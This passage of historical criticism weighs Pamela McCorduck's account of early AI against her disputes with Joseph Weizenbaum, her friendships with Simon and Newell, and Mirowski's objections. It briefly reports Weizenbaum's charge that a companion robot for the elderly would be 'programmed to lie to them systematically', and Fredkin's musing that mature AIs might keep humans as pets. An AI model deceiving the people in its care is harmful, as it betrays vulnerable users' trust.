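In her memoir, McCorduck called Weizenbaum's book "poorly argued, impressionistic, full of exaggerations" and simply wrong. Her main complaint was that it caricatured people she knew, passing off "fictional stereotypes as authentic portraits". Weizenbaum had written at length about the narrowness of anyone who believed a computer could think, and she asked who these stunted people were supposed to be. Simon delighted in music, painting, languages and literature. Minsky composed serious music, Feigenbaum sang in choirs and McCarthy took risky political stands.

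Weizenbaum did describe people as types. His book has an unkind portrait of the "compulsive programmer", and he called his colleagues the "artificial intelligentsia", a label McCorduck cheerfully borrowed for her memoir's subtitle. But when he attacked Simon by name, he was attacking a theory. In an earlier essay, Weizenbaum (1975) quotes Simon's claim that an ant is quite simple, and that its path looks complicated only because the ground is. Simon said the same of human beings. Weizenbaum thought this an impoverished account of a person, and Simon's love of painting doesn't answer that objection. One could even cite Simon's many interests as evidence for Weizenbaum's view.

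McCorduck also objected to Weizenbaum's argument that AI could bring about another Holocaust. She answered that the most repressive societies of the time, China and the Soviet Union, were managing with "ballpoint pens and the gun". This is a good reply to anyone who thinks tyranny needs computers, but it doesn't address whether computers would make tyranny easier or whether a machine should treat a psychiatric patient. Lederberg had made a better objection in 1976. Weizenbaum feared that people who saw human beings as machines would treat them as mere machines, but Lederberg pointed out that the Nazis did not see people this way. They believed in a special life force and thought their own people had more than an equal share of it.

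McCorduck directly answered Weizenbaum's moral claim that computers should not act as judges. In *Machines Who Think*, she replied that, as a woman, she would sooner take her chances with an impartial machine. She was comparing the computer with the judges women actually faced, while his case relied on a picture of human wisdom at its best. But her argument assumes that the machine is impartial. In her memoir, she described how two journalists had shown that algorithms used in criminal sentencing were unintentionally racist. A machine that learns from the decisions of biased judges may well repeat them, so her argument holds only for machines that someone has checked for bias.

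McCorduck also claims in her memoir that computers can now make the "fine, even humane, judgments" that Weizenbaum had believed they could not. If she is right, this refutes his argument about competence, but it doesn't answer his fear about what patients would come to think of themselves, because that fear had never depended on the machine performing badly.

### The right arm

In *Machines Who Think*, McCorduck also offered an explanation of why Weizenbaum had turned against his field. She suggested that his decline as a scientist, which the memoir calls his "professional detumescence", might be connected to his rise as the field's moral critic. Her evidence was thin. Somebody had told her in confidence that Weizenbaum so admired a piece of AI work that he would have given his right arm to do it. She took this as confirming her guess that he had been unable to do science and had turned to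 moralising. She added that his colleagues widely believed it.

On 9 November 1979 Weizenbaum telephoned McCorduck. He went through the book's errors for much of forty minutes and accused her of posing as neutral. He then asked who had told her about the right arm, which she thought was the real point of the call. She refused to say. She said she had disclosed the story with regret but believed it, and asked whether it was untrue. He did not reply. She learned only near the end that he was calling from West Berlin, at three dollars a minute, and not from the small town of Berlin, New Hampshire.

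Weizenbaum's silence proves very little. He may well have made the remark, since scientists often admire work they wish they had done, but that is not an admission of failure. He could hardly complain that McCorduck kept her source's name secret, because he had done the same in 1976, when McCarthy pressed him to name the author of an internal memo he had quoted. But Weizenbaum was quoting a document, while McCorduck relied on an unnamed person's report of a remark to support a judgment on his career.

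Even if Weizenbaum's research had faltered, his moral doubts could have been the cause, since a scientist who comes to think that his field is doing harm is likely to do less work in it. McCorduck dated his fight with Colby to the mid-1960s, when ELIZA was new and he was hardly a failure. The colleagues who believed that failure had made him a critic were the people he had been attacking. McCarthy had already blamed the book on quarrels over jobs, and Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, told McCorduck in 1983 that Weizenbaum lacked a doctorate and that his research had "gone nowhere". Such gossip might be a reason to discount what Weizenbaum said about his colleagues' characters, but it has no bearing on whether a computer should practise psychotherapy.

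Weizenbaum's views also have a better explanation in a wider tradition of social criticism. Loeb (2021), in *The Lamp and the Lighthouse*, places him in that tradition, drawing on his correspondence with Lewis Mumford, a historian who had been criticising modern technology for decades. Loeb objects to the habit of treating Weizenbaum as "a lone Jeremiah howling in the wilderness". McCarthy had also noticed his association with such critics, and held it against him. Mumford had never tried and failed to write an AI program, so people could evidently arrive at such views without that disappointment.

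### The geriatric robot

In 1983 McCorduck and Feigenbaum published *The Fifth Generation*, which urged the United States to match a Japanese government project to build computers that could reason. Dertouzos warned her that Weizenbaum had written a review and was walking the halls at MIT, rubbing his hands together. The New York Review of Books printed it on 27 October. Weizenbaum began with their prediction that intellectuals who ignored the computer would end up in "a quaint museum of the intellect". He replaced the words for the computer with a blank and invited readers to fill in "national socialism", which would make the prediction sound as if it might come from Goebbels at a book burning. He suggested that with other words the speaker might be Marx, Pinochet or Stalin. In her memoir McCorduck remembered the list as Mussolini, Hitler and Pinochet.

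The game was unfair, since almost any confident forecast sounds sinister with "national socialism" in the middle of it. But most of the review was about the book. Weizenbaum objected to a robot companion for old people, which McCorduck had invented to lighten a technical text. It would listen to the same stories again and again without getting bored, and the book added, "And it means it." Weizenbaum replied that such a robot was "programmed to lie to them systematically". ELIZA had raised the same problem, because it seemed to understand and did not. He also noted that the Pentagon's research agency had spent about $500 million on computer research, and urged students to find out what their work would be used for.

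Weizenbaum also found a factual problem. The book mentioned a "long argument that computers would never exhibit intelligence" by the mathematician John von Neumann and called it his last published writing, but Weizenbaum knew of no such document. McCorduck had already attributed the opinion to von Neumann in the summary of chapter 3 of *Machines Who Think*.

Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Weizenbaum exchanged letters in the issue of 8 December. Feigenbaum and McCorduck called him "the Torquemada of computing" and announced that they had stopped work on the robot to build him a program that could recognise "an obvious sendup". They also answered his fill-in-the-blank game by saying that if he put "reading and writing" into the blank, he would find that much of the world's wickedness depended on those too. This was a good joke and a fair point about guilt by association, but they did not address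 von Neumann or the Pentagon, as Weizenbaum noticed. He added that explaining the robot as a joke did not help, because even machines invented as a send-up "can (and will) be created".

McCorduck's own memoir proves him right on this. In it, she reported that a robot called Pearl had reminded elderly people in Pittsburgh and Cleveland to take their medicine, and she described several later machines for the old and disabled. By then she was in her seventies and wanted one herself, writing "Sign me up."

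She also had a serious defence of using machines for care. She wondered whether Weizenbaum had ever looked after an old person, or just thought that somebody should ("some woman, let's face it"). She expected that by 2030 half of all working adults would be informal caregivers, and saw no way for an economy to provide so much individual human care. This is her best reply to him in any of her work, because if there are too few people to do the work, banning machines leaves somebody alone in bed or lets caregiving take over a daughter's life. Anyone who argues from human dignity has to consider those people too. But her reply doesn't answer the charge of deceit, since a robot can lift a patient without pretending to enjoy his stories.

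McCorduck and Weizenbaum met once more, at a festival in Linz in 1984. The memoir gives only her account of the meeting. Over coffee he began to speak of the Holocaust. She told him, for the third time by her count, that her husband had left Germany three years later than he had and had lost nearly all his relatives. His face "crumpled", and he could only repeat "Well" several times. She concluded that he had depended on a moral superiority that he now had to give up. When he warned in his lecture that the German military used computers, a young artist beside her muttered that it also used knives and forks. That remark answers the argument as she reported it, but not the different point he had made in the review, that the military was paying for the research and would get weapons out of it.

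### What she later accepted

By 2019 McCorduck had conceded that Weizenbaum would "certainly prove to be prophetic" about companies and governments using AI to track people. In 1976 he had predicted that governments would use automatic speech recognition for snooping, and cited newspaper reports that the National Security Agency was already sorting cable and telex traffic by computer. He thought telephone calls were spared only because machines could not yet understand them. Lederberg took the danger seriously, but noted that the same invention would free millions of office workers from typing out other people's words.

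McCorduck qualified her concession by calling the tracking "a human failure, enabled by, but not the fault of, AI". Weizenbaum would hardly have disagreed, since he addressed his warnings to the people who built and bought the machines. Her old example of China, which once needed only pens and guns, also now counted against her argument. China had facial recognition and scores for its citizens, and she described in the memoir how it was selling such systems abroad.

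In a late chapter, "Doing the Right Things", she wrote that she had considered sending her medical records to a Silicon Valley firm that might have found a cure for a puzzling illness, but decided against it because she no longer trusted the industry. She did not say that she should have warned of such misuse sooner, but she explained why she still would not join Weizenbaum in renouncing the technology. To those who say we should simply pull the plug, she replied, "Who's we?" The whole world would have to agree to any halt. She also thought it unseemly for the privileged to block research that might bring knowledge and ease to people who had neither, and added that great moralists of the past had defended slavery.

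This is a strong argument against a few people deciding for everyone. But Weizenbaum also asked individual scientists to "learn to say 'No!'", which requires no worldwide agreement. In the same chapter McCorduck described Google employees who did this in 2018. They protested against work for the Defense Department, and the company decided not to renew a contract. She shared their revulsion at the thought of their work harming people, but she had been born in England under German bombing and could not be a pacifist.

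Almost fifty years after Weizenbaum's book came out, The New Republic called it underrated and newly relevant. It cited a post by OpenAI's head of safety, who felt "heard & warm" after an emotional conversation with ChatGPT's voice mode and wondered whether therapy was like that. Weizenbaum was right that people would confide in such machines, even when they know how the machines work. But the anecdotes about his secretary and Yershov are not enough to show whether confiding in machines makes people think less of themselves, as he feared.

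## Was she partial to the AI researchers?

On the telephone in November 1979, Weizenbaum complained to McCorduck about how she had treated him. He also told her that she was a partisan, and that it was fraudulent to present herself in *Machines Who Think* as neutral, even distant. A reader might also suspect that the founders shaped the text, since three of them read it before publication. Historians have since objected to what her choice of story left out. Each of these charges needs its own evidence, because a writer can be open about her sympathies and still tell a lopsided story.

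### Did she hide her sympathies?

McCorduck replied to Weizenbaum that she had started out neutral but had become excited by the audacity of the project. According to her memoir, he conceded during the call that she had admitted her partisanship in print. If so, she can hardly have deceived anyone about it. She called the book a "personal inquiry" in its subtitle, and when an anonymous reviewer of the manuscript objected to its personal reactions and opinions, she thought they were the point. In the summary of her first chapter, she called modern AI the "most successful" instance of a long Western tradition, which few neutral observers would have said in 1979.

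Her claim that she began as neutral is harder to accept. She considered herself agnostic when she thought of the book in 1973, but she meant that she could not judge the science. She had known people in the field since 1960, found them more exciting than anyone she had ever met, and "easily gave them the benefit of the doubt". In November 1974 McCorduck wrote in her journal that she thought she would now welcome a new form of intelligence alongside humans. Simon liked to ask whether people should let computers replace them if the computers shared human values and could preserve them better, and she astonished him by not rejecting the idea out of hand. The entry in which she called herself no longer disinterested came four months after the November one, when she had described her life among computers to some sceptical schoolteachers. She did not interview Dreyfus until July 1976, so she had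 taken the field's side well before she questioned its best-known opponent.

She was less open about her friendships. Philip Mirowski, an economist and historian of science at Notre Dame, reviewed the book in *AI Magazine* in 2003 and objected that she had not revealed how far her close relations with computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon had influenced it. The memoir shows that they were close. Simon walked home past McCorduck's house and stopped for a sherry almost every week. From the autumn of 1976, while she was still writing about Simon's critics, McCorduck and her husband also met regularly with the Simons, the Newells, and the novelist Mark Harris and his wife to discuss subjects such as excellence. She called the group the Squirrel Hill Sages, after their part of Pittsburgh. One evening they discussed criticism, and Simon described a kind of critic who is only interested in advancing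 an agenda, with the work as "the innocent victim". McCorduck recalled that everyone there recognised the type.

Her husband headed the department that Newell and Simon had helped to found. She thought its members had agreed to cooperate with her partly to keep her busy, so that she would not try to take him away from Pittsburgh. In the spring of 1978, before the book went to press, Simon wrote a letter supporting her for tenure. A reader comparing her judgment of Simon with her judgment of Dreyfus would want to know about these ties, which the words "personal inquiry" do not convey. The ties do not prove that she misreported anybody.

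### The founders as readers

Weizenbaum noticed that McCorduck had thanked Newell, Simon and Minsky for reading the final manuscript, and said he could tell from this whose side she was on. She answered that they had read it only for technical content, but her journal shows that they went further. In 1977 Newell sent her four single-spaced pages of comments and, a few days later, more on her persona in the book, which is not a technical matter. Minsky at first wrote only "Just lovely", which made her wonder whether he had read the manuscript, but he later commented in detail.

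Simon's main worry was that McCorduck had misjudged the historical impact of the Logic Theorist and the information-processing model, which he and Newell had presented at Dartmouth in 1956. On 7 October 1977 he and McCorduck argued about whether people had seen the model as important at the time. They went through an early version of Minsky's paper "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence" and found that people apparently had not, and Simon gave way. She decided to write that a change of paradigm had been heralded at Dartmouth but not recognised. The next day she worked out why it had gone unrecognised, and in the evening she telephoned Simon to ask whether her explanation was plausible. Simon, who had spent the day searching his own archives for an answer, thought it was.

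This was good practice in one respect, because she checked a participant's memory against a document from the period and trusted the document. But she then asked the same participant to approve her new account of his importance, which still credited him and Newell with a revolution that others had failed to notice. Weizenbaum complained that she had misquoted and misunderstood him, and she does not seem to have given him a similar chance to object before publication.

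McCorduck's published journal entries do not show the founders rewriting her chapters on the critics. The founders also did not get the book they wanted. McCorduck recalled that each complained about different things, and that she had to resist writing the book each had in mind. After publication, Newell sent her three pages of mostly praise, calling the book "not merely history but an entry into the intellectual lists", but he also told her that she should not have ignored linguistics and psychology, because doing so distorted things. When McCarthy was asked years later why computer scientists did not write their own histories, he said that this was not their job, but that the existing histories were not very good.

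The money for McCorduck's work did come from the AI researchers' side. She needed it for travel and for someone to transcribe her tapes. The Office of Naval Research said it would think about her request, the National Science Foundation pointed out that she was not a trained historian, and the National Endowment for the Humanities turned her down at once. Then an anonymous donor at MIT paid. McCorduck learned only after publication that the donor was Ed Fredkin, one of the people she had interviewed, whose private foundation supported oddball projects. Fredkin was interested in her subject himself, and expected that mature AIs would find humans dull and might keep them as pets.

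McCorduck did not know the donor's name, so she could not flatter them. But she knew that the donor was at MIT and took a great interest in the project, and she later wrote that the book would not have existed without the money. Independent funders had passed up the chance to support it. Years later she asked a historian of science why no one from that field had been around at the start, and the historian replied, a little embarrassed, "we weren't sure it would turn out to be important."

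### What the story left out

Mirowski mainly objected to McCorduck's account of where AI came from, and he mentioned the critics only in passing. He called the book internalist, meaning that it explains the science through the ideas of the scientists themselves and leaves out funders, users and other fields. McCorduck had written that AI "did not originate in the search for solutions to practical problems". Mirowski thought it largely did. He traced it to operations research, the use of mathematics to help armies and companies make decisions, which had flourished during the Second World War. By the mid-1950s its practitioners risked being ranked with accountants. As Mirowski tells it, Newell and Simon wanted to take on the ill-defined problems that generals and chief executives face, and they needed programs that could do more than calculate.

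McCorduck had heard something like this from J. C. Shaw, who told her in an interview on 16 June 1975 that he had seen AI as "a way of going beyond the limits of operations research". Mirowski found the remark in her transcript but not in her book. According to him, she mentioned operations research only twice, once in connection with the Victorian inventor Charles Babbage and once when she noted that Newell and Simon had first delivered their forecasts of AI's successes to the Operations Research Society of America. Dreyfus began his attack with these forecasts. They may have been partly a sales pitch to a neighbouring profession about what it could become, which would help to explain why they were so bold.

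Mirowski also found two institutions missing from McCorduck's account. The first was RAND, where Newell, Simon and Shaw developed the Logic Theorist. RAND already had a tradition of expecting people to put their ideas into code, and Mirowski thought a group formed there in 1950 had a better claim than the Dartmouth conference to be the turning point. The second was the Pentagon's research agency, on which AI depended heavily from 1962 to 1975. McCorduck must have known that the military paid for such work, since she had asked the Navy to pay for hers.

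He blamed much of this on Simon, whose "exuberant opinions and personality" he detected throughout the book. He saw Simon's influence in the central place of symbolic AI, the choice of Dartmouth and the disdain for philosophers. But Mirowski also noted that Simon had said many times, in interviews and in print, that the history of AI went back almost to the beginnings of operations research, and he could not explain why McCorduck left this out. Her omission counts against his explanation, since Simon would surely have included the point if he had dictated the story.

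McCorduck's own background explains the omission better. She recalled planning the book around Homer's robots, the talking brass heads of medieval legend and Frankenstein's monster, and expecting it to thrill her colleagues in the English department. She took the terms "Hellenic" and "Hebraic" from Matthew Arnold's *Culture and Anarchy*, which she had read in her first year at college. She was a novelist who wanted to tell how an ancient dream came true, and she had little use for military logistics. Mirowski had a preferred story too, and referred his readers to his own book, *Machine Dreams* (2002), for the background.

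McCorduck's omissions also affect how the critics look, though Mirowski did not develop the point. He distinguished programs meant to simulate human thinking, and perhaps replace people, from programs meant to help people do their jobs. Dreyfus, Searle and Penrose argued about the first kind, while the second satisfied the clients and took up most of the programming. In a history that treats simulation as the whole of AI, anyone who attacks it seems to oppose the entire field. What McCorduck left out about funding matters even more for Taube, who had complained about public spending, and for Weizenbaum, who worried about the Pentagon. A reader who has learned little about who paid for AI may well find such complaints irrelevant and more readily accept wounded pride as the explanation for them.

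Britain's slow start in AI shows how a critic can get too much blame. In a 1999 journal entry, McCorduck blamed Sir James Lighthill's 1973 report, which she said had "more or less killed AI funding" there. She did not hold Lighthill solely responsible, since others had acted on the report and more had failed to resist it. Mirowski traced the delay back to the 1950s and 1960s, when British operations researchers made little use of computers and had no ambition to advise at the highest level. The report could still have done great harm, but if he is right, Britain was already behind when Lighthill wrote it.

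The disdain for philosophers is plainer in the memoir than in what Mirowski quoted. McCorduck wrote there that Harpy, a 1970s Carnegie Mellon speech program with a thousand-word vocabulary, demonstrated how much understanding depends on context. She acknowledged that philosophers had long said this, but complained that they had only asserted it, whereas "Harpy was proof". Dreyfus had argued for the importance of context in 1965. A working program is a different kind of evidence, but McCorduck accepted a point the critics had made and gave the researchers the credit.

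Garvey made a broader charge in 2021. He wrote that most histories of AI came from insiders and developers, with McCorduck first on his list, who told triumphant stories of progress interrupted by only two critics, Dreyfus and Searle. The charge fits later histories better than her 1979 book. Searle began thinking about AI only after the book came out, and she had given Weizenbaum's objections their own chapter. She had also singled out Taube, although she called him an extremist. She was an insider through her friends and her marriage, not a developer. Garvey's list of neglected critics includes two mathematicians from within the technical community, Richard Bellman and Hubert Dreyfus's brother Stuart. Such critics are hard to reconcile with a theory that opponents of AI are defending human superiority against a machine they do not understand.

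McCorduck also did a lot to help anyone who wanted to correct her. She interviewed both Dreyfus and Weizenbaum, and she printed insults that reflected badly on the researchers, such as Simon's description of the RAND paper as garbage. On her web page for the 2004 edition, she told readers that the tapes, transcripts and working drafts were in the library archives at Carnegie Mellon. Mirowski used them against her, taking from them, besides Shaw's remark, a 1974 comment by Minsky that Newell and Simon had "always pretended" to be interested in how humans work. If her first concern had been to protect her friends, she would not have left this material where a hostile historian could find it.

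A review in the journal *AI & Society*, *Pamela McCorduck and A.K. Peters (eds): Machines who think* (2004), called it brave to reprint a technical book "without changes" after twenty-five years. But the new edition quotes Dreyfus less, because he had refused permission for the quotations.

### Praise and blame

McCorduck's colleagues in the English department at Pittsburgh considered her for tenure in the spring of 1978, more than a year before the book came out. Some said the book showed that she had "sold out to the machines". The department supported her by only two to one, and the dean put off a decision until the university could see how reviewers received the book. Her 1976 article in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, which called the humanities demoralised and out of date, had also given offence. In her memoir, McCorduck answered that people sell out by doing work they dislike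 for better pay, while she was doing what she loved and "getting nothing but grief". This is a good answer about the money, but her colleagues were right that her loyalties had moved.

The review that pleased her most was by Philip Morrison, in the March 1980 issue of *Scientific American*. He called the book witty, informed and judicious. Her publisher, W. H. Freeman, was the magazine's book-publishing arm. According to McCorduck, her editor said that Morrison usually went out of his way to avoid reviewing Freeman's books for this reason. That would make his praise more impressive, but the editor had an interest in promoting the book. The magazine praised the book again in 2004, when the book had a different publisher, and John Casti praised it in *Nature*. Neither of these later reviews has an obvious conflict of interest.

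The Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln and the publisher CRC Press both quote Simon as saying that the book "continues to be the most reliable source on the first couple of decades", and both date the quote March 2004. Simon died in 2001, so the date must belong to the edition or its publicity. A few months before his death, he emailed McCorduck to urge her to get the book back into print, joking that every thinking machine would want a copy. He was well placed to judge whether she had described his work correctly, but he was also one of the book's main characters, so his approval doesn't show whether she was fair to his opponents.

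On her web page, McCorduck also quoted the opening of Mirowski's review, where he said that no popular book on AI had been more successful and that hers had set the pattern for later histories. The quotation stops before his objections begin. The review appeared in the magazine of the AI researchers' own professional association, whose founding president was Newell.

In 1984, Christianity Today's *If a machine learns to think, what will it have in mind?* compared McCorduck with Weizenbaum. The magazine found his solutions unsatisfactory but credited him with raising crucial questions. It called McCorduck the "head cheerleader" for general readers and said she was "deliriously happy" with the idea that man as we have defined him is obsolete. "Cheerleader" is fair enough, since she recalled wanting the AI enterprise, "theirs and mine", to succeed, but "deliriously" fits less well with her later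 web page, where she agreed that the dangerous scenarios were "entirely plausible" and said she thought the chance worth taking.
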